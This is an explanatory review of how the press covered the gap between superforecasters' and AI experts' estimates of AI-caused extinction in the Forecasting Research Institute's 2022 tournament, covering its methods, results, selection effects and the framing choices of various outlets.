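# Press coverage of the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts on extinction risk

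## The 2022 tournament: who forecast, what they were asked and what they answered

Superforecasters and AI experts disagree about how likely artificial intelligence is to wipe out humanity by 2100. The best-known estimates come from a forecasting tournament held in 2022. Superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting contests, put the chance at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the tournament and published the results in July 2023. Reporters and commentators began covering the disagreement that month and were still writing about it, and about similar later results, in 2026.

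Estimates of extinction risk were already circulating before the tournament. People who work on AI often give a p(doom), their probability of extinction or some comparable disaster, usually with no fixed definition or date. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had published a table of his own estimates in his book *The Precipice*, and many people cited them although they were one man's judgment. In the summer of 2021, Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and a research director at FRI, applied with Tetlock for a grant to do something more systematic. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karger said his team had searched the existing literature on AI risk and found definitions ranging from people finding AI annoying to AI killing everyone. The team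 spent about six months writing its own definitions.

### Superforecasters and their record

Matthews (2023), in the Vox article *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast*, reports that Tetlock's studies led him to conclude that forecasting talent is very unevenly distributed. Much of the evidence came from a geopolitical forecasting contest sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's entry, gives its own account in *Superforecasters smashed all accuracy records in their first-ever competition*. In 2012 the research team put elite forecasters, from the top 2% of its pool, into five teams of twelve and bet that they would beat every other entrant, which they did. The title is a company's boast about its own product, but Karger also says research supports the central point that people who forecast well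 on these questions continue to do so.

Superforecasters had built their record on shorter-term questions. Karger's examples are who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be and whether a certain country would see protests, all settled within a year or two. The tournament asked about the period up to 2100, which was 78 years away. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, says nobody had evaluated superforecasters over such a span. She adds that there is little evidence of their accuracy on technical subjects like AI or on events without precedent, but that they may be less prone to groupthink than specialists.

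The small size of the probabilities is a separate difficulty. Most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from questions where the true answer lies between 20% and 80%, according to Karger, and people who are good at telling 40% from 60% may not be good at telling 1% from one in a million. The latter skill is also very hard to test. If people forecast many events that each have a one-in-a-billion chance, in all likelihood none will happen, and those who said 1% will look about as accurate as those who said one in a million.

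The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) chose the experts for their knowledge, so they had no record of scored predictions comparable to the superforecasters'. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups scored about the same on the short-term questions that had resolved, and that accuracy showed no link to beliefs about long-run risk.

### Who took part

Hadshar counts 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The last two figures are probably swapped, because her table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions and the tournament's full report lists 80 experts. Either way, roughly half the participants were superforecasters.

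The full report classes only 32 participants as experts on AI. The rest of the expert half worked on biological risk, nuclear weapons, climate or long-run risks in general. Of the AI experts, 30 answered the question about an AI catastrophe and 29 answered the one about extinction. The median answer of those 29 people is the 3% that news stories attribute to "AI experts".

FRI recruited the 29 experts by writing to academic labs, companies and think tanks and asking its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants screened them for expertise. The result was not a random sample. Karger calls it a convenience sample and the recruitment somewhat ad hoc. He says the experts were perhaps younger than the word "expert" suggests, and that some had ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and in which many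 people see AI as a leading danger to humanity. According to the full report, as quoted by a reader in the comments under FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Karger is not sure that the experts who took part were unusually worried. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on the problem to join a four-month exercise, and the participating experts' figures were similar to those in earlier surveys. Selection also affected the superforecasters. Three of them told Karger that they would not join because they thought the risks were not real and the experts were wrong, and that they would rather do crosswords. If these three were typical of those who stayed away, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general.

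### How the tournament ran

Forecasting began in June 2022 and went through four stages. In the first, participants forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's answers. FRI then put superforecasters and experts into separate teams and let them revise their forecasts. In the third stage, it merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts so that the two sides had to argue with each other directly. In the last, participants could read the other teams' forecasts and reasoning, and revise their own forecasts once more.

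Participants had to explain themselves at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and FRI awarded the winners cash. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023), an economic report that relies heavily on the tournament's results, estimates that people typically put in dozens of hours. Karger followed the discussions live and found some excellent, while others reminded him of two ten-year-olds fighting over something neither understood. Experts repeatedly cited Ord's book, and superforecasters replied that it was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

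The tournament had 59 questions. Every participant had to answer the ones about disaster, for each of several causes and for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each participant also received a random selection of the other questions, which were mostly shorter-term, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost.

FRI defined a catastrophe, for the disaster questions, as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000. The extinction threshold is very hard to meet. Several teams argued that millions of people live in remote places and that a hostile AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. The definition also leaves out outcomes that many people would call the end of the human story. For example, it would not count as extinction if AI systems took permanent control of the world and a million people lived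 on under them.

FRI closed the forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time the results came out in July 2023, public discussion of AI had changed greatly, but the participants had not updated their answers.

### Paying for answers about 2100

On the short-term questions, FRI could pay people for being right. It held part of its grant in escrow for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters can expect to do best by stating what they believe. To illustrate with a simple rule of this type, the penalty could be the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance would then have an expected penalty of 0.16 for saying 20%, 0.25 for saying 50% to look cautious, and 0.20 for saying zero to look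 bold.

None of this works for questions about 2100. Hardly anyone will adjust a forecast today for ten dollars in 78 years, and someone who correctly predicts extinction probably won't be alive to be paid. So FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. On each long-run risk question, participants gave their own belief, which earned them nothing, and predicted the answers of the superforecasters and the experts. Those two predictions earned money if they came close, and FRI could check them immediately.

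The reasoning is that if forecasters expect a group of careful people to get near the truth, and can't see the group's answers, their best way to predict those answers is to work out the truth themselves. Karger admits that this depends on the choice of group. Someone asked to guess what a random New Yorker thinks about a hard question should say 50%, whatever the facts. He and his colleagues had tried the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions with answers they could check. A third of the people had no incentive, a third earned money for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, and a third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid one. That is decent evidence that the method works for short-run questions, but nobody knows whether it works for questions about the end of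 the century.

Hadshar describes the tournament's long-run forecasts as incentivised, which is true in the sense just given. But Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the report mostly uses people's own beliefs, which they were not paid for. The design therefore would not support a report that forecasters had money at stake on the 0.38% figure.

### The answers on AI

The figures below are medians from Hadshar's write-up. Half of each group gave a higher number and half a lower one.

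| Question | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dies within five years) | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction (population falls below 5,000) | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI narrows over longer periods when measured as a ratio, but widens when measured in percentage points. The experts' figure is 200 times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2030, about 37 times by 2050 and about 8 times by 2100. The difference grows from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. A journalist can therefore correctly write that the experts thought AI extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely, or that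 the two groups were less than three points apart. Karger declined to choose between the measures. He said the ratio matters for multiplying the probability by the cost of a disaster, while the difference in points matters for bringing a risk under a fixed level such as 5%.

Clancy asks whether faster science is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics, and finds that the answer can depend on which group's forecasts one uses, since the two groups were also far apart on biotechnology. Using the superforecasters' numbers, faster science is worth the danger unless one puts an enormous value on the distant future. Using the experts' numbers, it may not be if one values the future at more than a hundred years of present welfare.

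The medians also don't show how widely forecasters disagreed within each group. One superforecaster gave AI a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2030, while the superforecasters' median was one in a million. Among all participants who gave an answer above zero, forecasts near the top of the range were tens of thousands of times as high as those near the bottom. The eightfold difference between the superforecasters' and AI experts' medians is modest by comparison, and phrases like "superforecasters think" and "AI experts think" gloss over the disagreement within each group. The report's narrow confidence intervals can mislead readers because they show how precisely FRI estimated each group's median, not how unsure any single forecaster was.

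Hadshar looked at the fifth of each group that had best predicted other people's answers, and found a pattern that lends some support to the lower figures. Among superforecasters, these 16 people had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%, which is lower than the figure for superforecasters as a whole. If people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting the future, this favors the superforecasters' estimates. But the experts' top fifth was five people. The two groups also predicted the experts' answers about equally well, so the superforecasters' lead in this scoring came entirely from predicting each other, and they are a small social circle who have talked about forecasting for years.

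The estimates for disaster from any cause were higher. The Forecasting Research Institute announced that the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 20% chance of catastrophe, against 1% and 9% for the median superforecaster. These figures are easy to confuse with those for AI alone. Karger mixed them up later in the same interview, when he recalled the AI gap as 6% against 1%.

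The experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Forecasters can estimate the frequency of such events from a long physical record, and Karger takes the agreement as a sign that the experts did not merely inflate every small probability. The experts' estimates for other risks were consistently higher than the superforecasters'. On nuclear war, the specialists gave roughly a 0.5% chance of extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters 0.07%.

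### Results that a short story could omit

Anyone with 600 words and a deadline will print 0.38% and 3% and perhaps the totals. Several other findings change how those numbers look.

Of the causes of extinction they considered, the superforecasters thought AI the most likely, with about five times the probability of nuclear war and some thirty times that of engineered and natural pathogens together. For catastrophe, they put nuclear weapons first at 4%, compared with 2.13% for AI.

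Both groups also expected AI to become very capable. The experts' median forecast for when an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, would exist was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts thought an AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters thought this would happen by 2050. The groups disagreed about how such systems would affect the world. Experts gave a 25% chance that global economic output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% or 3%.

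In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, defining it as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy just as deeply. The 78 superforecasters who replied had given a median of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. On the new assumption, they gave 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The AI experts who replied went from 2% to 6%. Hadshar writes that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecast, but some of the increase may come from the wording. The original question asked about extinction caused by AI, while the later one, as she quotes it, asked about human extinction without naming a cause, and the superforecasters' figure for all causes was already 1%.

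The numbers are also hard to reconcile with each other. If the risk is 1% given general AI by 2070 and 0.225% overall, the chance of general AI by 2070 can be at most 22.5%, because the overall risk includes the risk from that scenario. Yet the same group's median date for advanced AI was 2060, which would suggest a higher chance. The definitions differed, and medians of separate questions need not be consistent in the way one person's beliefs should be, so this doesn't show that any forecaster was inconsistent. Still, a story that treats 0.38% as a precise estimate is relying on it too much.

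The two groups disagreed much less about what to do about the risk. FRI asked participants before and after the tournament how they would split an extra $10,000 among the various dangers, how they would assign 100 new researchers, and how they would spend $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything. Both groups gave AI the largest share in every case except the superforecasters' second answer on the $50 billion, where AI came second to nuclear weapons. Hadshar guesses that they saw AI as underfunded at present but thought nuclear risk deserved more in total. Readers who knew only the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast would probably not expect them to put AI first for new money.

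Few people changed their minds, which the organisers found the strangest result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the version published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 did fall from 6% in the first stage to 3% by the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, so the gap in percentage points roughly halved. Karger puts little weight on this, because the shift is statistically significant only if the forecasts are treated as independent, and the participants were arguing in teams while AI was in the news. According to another comment under FRI's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger says that those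 who stayed barely moved, so some of the change in the median may reflect who was left to answer. In a follow-up study, FRI looked again at why months of argument achieved so little.

Outside the tournament, FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public, who put AI extinction by 2100 at 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. The researchers then showed the same people a list of eight or ten rare events with their real probabilities and asked again. This time the median was one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Some people may have simply picked the smallest number on the list, since several respondents chose the lowest remaining number when FRI removed the rarest events. As of 2024 FRI had not tried this on the superforecasters or the experts. An FRI employee commented under the announcement that he would expect a weaker effect in both groups, which is plausible,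 but a weaker effect could still be large.

### Three readings of the gap

Writers covering these results can present the gap as a sign that the risk is overblown, as proof that nobody knows, or as a puzzle to explain.

The *overblown* reading is that the alarm about AI is probably exaggerated, because people with a proven forecasting record are fairly calm while people who work on AI are alarmed. The specialists may be overrating the importance of their own subject. This reading holds only if the superforecasters' skill at predicting next year's elections carries over to predictions about the end of the century. The *nobody knows* reading is that neither number should be believed or used to guide policy, because two serious groups studied the same question for months and their answers still differed by a factor of eight. Karger partly agrees, warning that the truth need not lie between the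 two figures. But he wants people to use both numbers and check whether a decision would change depending on which one they used.

Writers who take the *puzzle* reading leave open who is right and try to explain why the groups continue to disagree. The researchers took this reading themselves. Karger (2023) writes in *Forecasting existential risks*, the tournament's full report, that the most pressing practical question is why each side was so unmoved by the other's estimates. A story that only calls the gap surprising does not count as a puzzle reading. Its writer has to look for an explanation in the two groups' arguments or assumptions, or in how FRI chose them.

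Four features help to classify a story. The headline is the quickest to check but the least reliable, because an editor often writes it and it may suggest a verdict that isn't in the text. The ending also matters, since a story that closes with a dismissive superforecaster leaves a different impression from one that closes with a worried researcher, even if both contain the same facts. What the writer says about each group's record matters more. Calling superforecasters proven predictors without qualification pushes the reader towards *overblown*. Adding that their record covers only a year or two greatly weakens that effect, and saying that no one has any record on such questions points to *nobody knows*. The most important feature is the conclusion the writer openly tells the reader to draw, if there is one.

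These marks will often conflict. A reporter may mix all three readings by praising the superforecasters' record, then explaining why the groups differ, and finally saying that the future is unknowable. If the story has a conclusion, that determines which reading dominates. There seems to be no systematic content analysis of this coverage, so each such judgment rests on a close reading of one story and applies only to that story.

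## The first news reports, July 2023 to early 2024

FRI announced the tournament's results on 10 July 2023. Six weeks earlier, several hundred AI researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The presenter of the podcast Science Vs said in one episode that a lot of people, including entire nations, were "freaking out". The presenter mentioned Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT, a letter calling for a pause in AI development and the new extinction statement, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed.

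Readers that July could easily have taken the superforecasters' 0.38% as an answer to the people who signed. But the forecasters had finished more than eight months earlier, before ChatGPT came out. They had also not been far from the signatories on priorities, since both groups in the tournament gave AI the largest share of any new money for reducing such risks. (That question assumed the money would go to one existential danger or another, so it doesn't show that the superforecasters would have signed.)

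### A preview in April

The press reported the gap before FRI published it. *Generative AI. How generative models could go wrong* (Carmona, 2023), written for a website of Mexico's national university, summarises in Spanish an April 2023 Economist article of the same title. According to this summary, The Economist already had preliminary results from a study due that summer. In those results, the median AI expert put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 3.9%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

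The superforecasters' figure of 0.38% is the one FRI later published, but the experts' figure of 3.9% is higher than the final 3%. With the higher figure, the experts' estimate is about ten times the superforecasters' instead of about eight times. The 3.9% figure still appeared after July, for instance in TeddyW's *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* (2023), a post on an effective altruism forum.

Carmona took the preliminary results as a sign that the risks are exaggerated. He wrote that few researchers believe in the extreme scenarios and that the work with superforecasters supported the same conclusion, so the studies did not indicate an apocalypse for now. He still wanted research on controlling AI to continue and did not think rules should be lax.

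Part of his case rests on a misreading of a 2022 survey of about 700 researchers by the group AI Impacts. He reported that 5% of them were convinced advanced AI could be extremely bad, up to human extinction, but 5% was the median probability the researchers gave to such an outcome. At least half of them put the chance at 5% or more, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that few people take the danger seriously. The tournament's figure of 3.9% doesn't fit that claim either. His summary does not show how far The Economist itself shared this view.

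### The Economist's story and two short accounts of it

The Economist covered the subject again on the day of FRI's announcement, under the headline "What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?" The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which had organised the extinction statement, listed the story's headline and date in its newsroom without comment (CAIS, 2023).

*Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, on the digital policy site Digital Watch, summarises The Economist's story and quotes its main figures. The Economist reported that superforecasters saw a 2.1% chance of AI causing a catastrophe by the end of the century and a 0.38% chance of it causing extinction, while AI experts put the chances at 12% and 3%. All four numbers match FRI's. Including catastrophe was useful because a reader who sees only 0.38% may conclude that superforecasters think AI is safe.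 They saw about a one in fifty chance of an AI catastrophe, which today would mean over 800 million deaths.

The Forecasting Research Institute's own announcement opened its list of findings with the total risk from all causes and put the experts' figures before the superforecasters'. The Economist instead made AI the headline, which is understandable because AI had been in the news that spring and the two groups disagreed most about it.

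Digital Watch reports three explanations for the gap. Superforecasters accepted that AI could make other dangers worse but were more uncertain about the risks specific to AI. The groups also differed over how society would respond to AI and over the limits of human intelligence in dealing with risks.

These can be checked against Hadshar's summary of the arguments the forecasters wrote down. The teams did discuss AI as a multiplier of existing dangers, through biological weapons, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, as well as more exotic routes such as nanobots and technologies nobody has invented yet. They also disagreed about how society would respond. The less worried forecasters argued that people would refuse to put AI in charge of critical systems because the risk would be obvious, that regulation would work, and that AI would help with its own safety. The more worried ones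 replied that people would hand over control because AI would be so much more efficient, and that safety research was falling behind. The point about human intelligence probably corresponds to an argument over whether an AI system could keep improving itself until it found means of harm it had lacked before.

The explanations match what people argued about, but it is less certain that they account for the gap. Hadshar's summary pools the arguments of all the teams without giving the number of superforecasters or experts who held each one. "Uncertain" is also an odd word for the superforecasters' position, since someone who gives extinction a 0.38% chance is fairly sure that it won't happen. And different starting assumptions don't explain why months of argument failed to narrow the gap. Karger treats that as a separate scientific puzzle, because the forecasters were rewarded for persuading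 one another.

Digital Watch's item still fits the *puzzle* reading. Its headline is a "why" question, the reasons it gives concern the arguments, and it ends by referring readers to The Economist without saying who is right. This classification applies only to Digital Watch's summary, and the full Economist story may have leaned more towards one group.

The University of Pennsylvania, where Tetlock is a professor, also pointed readers to the story. Penn Today's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* is a single sentence under The Economist's headline, describing a working paper co-published by Tetlock that forecast the probability of an AI "Armageddon". It gives no numbers and doesn't mention superforecasters or experts. Someone who read only this notice would think Tetlock had worked out a probability, when he and his colleagues had collected other people's forecasts and found that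 they disagreed. Because the notice leaves out the gap between the two groups, none of the three readings applies to it.

### Freethink and Luckbox

Freethink, an online magazine about science and technology, also covered the tournament, and Big Think republished its story. Freethink reported that superforecasters had beaten intelligence analysts in earlier contests, doubted that this success would carry over to AI, and left readers to decide how much weight to give each group. The earlier success supports *overblown*, but the doubt about AI removes most of that support. The ending is closest to *nobody knows*, but only loosely, because it leaves readers to weigh the two estimates rather than telling them to ignore both.

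Luckbox, a magazine for investors, covered the disagreement around January 2024, half a year after the forecasts were published. Its article, *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?*, has a subtitle about the two groups' failure to agree on what will become of humanity. The article opens by remarking that smart people disagree. It gives the experts' estimate first, a 3% chance that AI will "snuff out humanity", followed by the forecasters' estimate of "less than 1%".

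Rounding the estimates to 3% and less than 1% hides most of the disagreement, because readers can tell only that the experts' figure is more than three times the superforecasters', not that it is eight times as high. Luckbox also introduces the 3% with the words "in a dire scenario", which wrongly suggests that the experts were asked to imagine that things were already going badly. The dire scenario is extinction itself, and 3% is the experts' estimate of the chance that it happens.

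Within a few sentences, Luckbox goes from calling the experts "a little apprehensive" and the chance of extinction slim to warning that the results "weren't all good news" and describing the experts' 12% estimate for catastrophe as frightening. Judged by its subtitle and opening, the story leans towards *nobody knows*, a reading the study gives limited support. FRI found that the groups failed to agree, but one of them could still be right.

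### A later retelling

The story was still circulating more than a year after publication, with new errors. In a book excerpt published by Built In as *Could AI Achieve Superintelligence?* (2024), the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski writes that The Economist had asked 15 AI experts and 89 superforecasters to assess extinction risks. FRI ran the exercise, not The Economist, and about twice that many AI experts answered the questions on AI.

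Sejnowski writes that the experts' estimates for catastrophe or extinction were almost ten times as high as the superforecasters'. That ratio is slightly too high for extinction and clearly too high for catastrophe, where the experts' 12% is less than six times the superforecasters' 2.13%. He also says the experts' pessimism did not change when they learned what the superforecasters thought. But the experts' median estimate for extinction halved during the tournament, though persuasion may not have been the cause.

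His conclusion is more thoughtful than his summary of the facts. He argues for the *nobody knows* reading on the grounds that people without data can only fall back on what they already believed, as they do in debates about extraterrestrial life. But he notes that the experts were also more pessimistic about nuclear war, where the world has 80 years of experience to go on, so a lack of data can't be the whole explanation. He calls the cause "still unclear" and ends by urging readers to move forward optimistically while preparing for surprises.

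### What the stories left out

The table compares three of these accounts with the results. A "no" for Digital Watch means only that its short summary omits the point, which The Economist may have covered. The column for Luckbox covers the opening of its story.

| | Tournament results | Digital Watch on The Economist | Luckbox, opening | Built In |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 (superforecasters; AI experts) | 0.38%; 3% | 0.38%; 3% | "less than 1%"; 3% | Experts almost ten times higher |
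| AI catastrophe by 2100 (superforecasters; AI experts) | 2.13%; 12% | 2.1%; 12% | Lower; 12% | Experts almost ten times higher |
| Explanation of the gap | Left as an open question | Views of AI's specific risks, society's response and human limits | None | "Still unclear" |
| Forecasts closed before ChatGPT | Yes, on 31 October 2022 | No | No | No |
| Spread within each group | Very wide | No | No | No |
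| Forecasts assuming advanced AI arrives | Yes, in a later survey | No | No | No |
| Both groups put AI first for new money | Yes, on most questions | No | No | No |
| Reading | *Puzzle* | *Puzzle* | Leans to *nobody knows* | *Nobody knows* |

The closing date would have been the easiest omission to fix, since adding it would have taken only half a sentence. The date matters because the forecasters were working from what they knew about AI in October 2022, and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* later reported that both groups had underestimated how fast it would progress. A journalist couldn't have known that in July 2023, but anyone who had spent the spring reading about ChatGPT could have wondered whether the forecasters would still make the same forecasts.

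The news coverage would have changed most if it had included the forecasts that assumed advanced AI would arrive. FRI's later survey asked about AI that could replace human labour and about "transformative" AI, which it defined as AI that makes global output grow by more than 15% in a year. Hadshar reports that, assuming transformative AI arrived by 2070, the experts put the chance of extinction at 3% by 2100 and 5% by 2200, while the superforecasters put it at 1% and 3%. Without that assumption, the same experts' figure for 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters'.

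On those numbers, much of the disagreement is about whether AI will transform the economy, and a reporter could have written a different article about that. The other definition gives weaker support for this reading, because the two groups remained far apart when they assumed AI that could replace human labour. Only 23 experts answered, and FRI had worded these questions more loosely than the tournament's. The result is only suggestive, but reporting it would have helped readers more than saying that the two sides can't agree.

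A story built on two medians also hides the spread of estimates within each group. Estimates from outside the tournament varied widely too. Hadshar lists several, cautioning that their definitions and dates differ. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus put extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' figure. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave 5% by 2070, and Fodor gave 0.0005% by 2120. The Metaculus figure fits poorly with the *overblown* reading, because it came from people who also forecast regularly but was closer to the experts' figure.

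### Did the wording favour one group?

None of the news stories openly took the superforecasters' side, but a neutral report can still favor one side through words such as "optimistic." In ordinary speech, "optimistic" is a compliment and "pessimistic" is close to a criticism, so readers may think the experts are gloomy people and discount what they say. Both words also describe temperament, while FRI collected estimates with written reasons. And "optimistic" is a strange description of people who saw a 9% chance that some disaster would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

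Digital Watch used "optimistic" as a comparison. Superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts, and it is difficult to say so as briefly in any other way. The headline may even favour the experts slightly, because asking why superforecasters are more optimistic treats the experts' view as normal and the superforecasters' view as the one that needs explaining. Sejnowski's excerpt in Built In instead treats the experts' pessimism as what needs explaining. Karger avoids the problem by asking why each group was so little persuaded by the other. No experiment seems to have measured how these wordings affect readers, and a single adjective probably has only a small effect.

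Accounts of past successes are likely to matter more, because they give readers a reason to believe one side. Built In describes superforecasters as having a record of accurate predictions on a wide range of issues, such as elections and outbreaks of war, but doesn't mention how far in advance they made those predictions. It gives no similar account of what the AI experts know. A reader would reasonably trust the superforecasters more, though nobody has a record on questions about 2100.

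The superforecasters' victories over experts are also less clear-cut than they sound. A commenter under *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* pointed out that the best-known comparison combined the superforecasters' predictions using a purpose-built method, but took the experts' predictions from a prediction market with little trading. The commenter added that the two groups did about equally well when both used prediction markets.

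Still, reporters have good reason to mention the superforecasters' record, which is why FRI invited them. Most people have never heard of superforecasters, whereas "expert" carries authority without explanation. If a reporter printed only 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from people who enter forecasting contests, nearly everyone would side with the experts, and the report would be tilted toward the experts instead.

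Background on superforecasters' record is fair only if it includes the record's limits. Freethink reported both their wins and the doubt about whether those wins apply to AI. Including the limits takes few words. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement introduced superforecasters as people with "a track record of predictive accuracy over short time horizons", and a reporter could have copied the last four words.

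## Commentators who trusted the superforecasters and those who did not, 2023 and 2024

Reporters mostly presented the two groups' figures side by side. Bloggers and forum users, several of whom had taken part in the tournament, argued about which group to believe. Signed articles that use the tournament to call the risk overblown seem to be rare, though opinion pages and policy institutes may have published some. Carmona drew that conclusion from the preliminary figures in April 2023. After July, that view appeared mainly in comment threads.

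### The case for the lower figure

The simplest argument for trusting superforecasters over domain experts is that they have predicted better in the past. *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), a post on the blog Wash Park Prophet, makes this argument. A commenter on an effective altruism forum went further and wrote that everyone should revise their views on AI risk, since Tetlock's research shows domain experts to be poor at prediction. The post doesn't draw that conclusion. It says that both groups rank AI high among the threats to humanity, and it calls the danger a genuine concern. A reader can therefore prefer the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% to the experts' 3% without concluding that the risk is overblown.

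Forecasters with good records don't all give low estimates of AI risk. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed to Samotsvety, a team with outstanding results in public forecasting contests, whose estimates are higher than the average superforecaster's.

Tetlock's contests, where superforecasters earned their title, could also have rewarded people whose forecasts for unlikely disasters were consistently too low. The contests scored people by the squared distance between forecast and outcome, which hardly penalises mistakes about rare events. If the true chance of something is 3%, a forecaster who says 0.38% will do worse than one who says 3% by an average of about 0.0007 points per question. Saying 50% when the true chance is 60% loses an average of 0.01 points, nearly fifteen times as much. A commenter who had managed one of Tetlock's superforecasters remembered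 that person often giving 0% to things that could realistically happen.

Skill at forecasting politics may not carry over to AI either. One forum user argued that geopolitics is unusually easy for amateurs to forecast, because they have read about it in the news all their lives and past wars and elections provide a reference class, a set of similar events from which to estimate how likely a new one is. Advanced AI has no obvious reference class. Someone else replied that superforecasters might be better qualified than AI experts, because AI would have to win some sort of struggle to wipe out humanity, and a forecaster has to estimate who would win. The answer depends partly on war, weapons and governments, which superforecasters follow and software developers don't need to. Both commentators seem partly right. AI experts should know more about how capable the systems will become, but it isn't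 clear that they know more about whether a very capable system could kill nearly everyone.

Supporters of the lower figure could add that the superforecasters' median fell slightly after months of debate with the experts. If the experts had a compelling case, people chosen for good judgment should have moved somewhat towards it. But the experts had heard the superforecasters' case too, and their final estimate was still eight times higher. Karger and colleagues write that the deadlock would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal reasoners who adjusted their probabilities to fit each piece of evidence. It is less puzzling if people on both sides were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and in that case the superforecasters' refusal to move is weak evidence that they were right.

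The remaining argument is about who becomes an expert. People who think AI may kill everyone are more likely to make a career of studying the danger, and their income and standing then depend on the danger being real. Several forum users objected that forecasters who came to believe in a high risk might have left forecasting to work on it, which would make the estimates of those who remained too low. They added that AI companies profit from playing the danger down, and that the same accusation applies equally to specialists on nuclear war or climate change, so it can't be used to identify which specialists are wrong. Selection of this kind probably raised the experts' figure somewhat, but that is no reason to think the superforecasters' figure of 0.38% is correct.

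### Failed prophecies

Bailey (2023) makes a related case for scepticism in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason that predates the tournament's results. He lists predictions of disaster that didn't come true. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. Bailey concludes that people should be sceptical of fears about AI, and that developers should learn by trial and error.

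The list of failed extinction forecasts is strong evidence against people who confidently predict extinction, but much weaker evidence against the tournament's AI experts, whose median forecast was a 3% chance that AI would wipe out humanity this century. That forecast will still look reasonable if the century passes without an extinction. Any list of past extinction forecasts will also contain only failures, because nobody would be alive to compile it if one had come true.

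Bailey opens by claiming that human beings are terrible at foresight, which would also count against the superforecasters if he applied it to them. He gives no probability of his own.

### Scott Alexander's essay

Some people who worried about AI welcomed challenges to their views. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants to reduce the risk, awarded FRI $75,000 for its write-up of the tournament and invited further challenges to the thinking behind those grants.

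In *The Extinction Tournament*, published in July 2023, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, eleven times the experts' median and almost ninety times the superforecasters'. He asked whether he was allowed to simply disagree with the combined judgment of experts and proven forecasters, as people who deny the moon landings do.

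Alexander considered whether bad incentives, too little expertise or unlucky timing had spoiled the result. He suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that some of the "AI experts" might be people who make robot arms. He also thought that a couple of months of discussion, split with a dozen other questions, might be too little for even a clever person to understand the subject.

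One early piece of evidence on timing favored the experts. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had probably already cost around $60 million. A forum user who shared this comparison made the fair point that forecasts of slow progress tend to be proved wrong early, while forecasts of fast progress can't be proved wrong until their date arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute later found that the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than the experts had.

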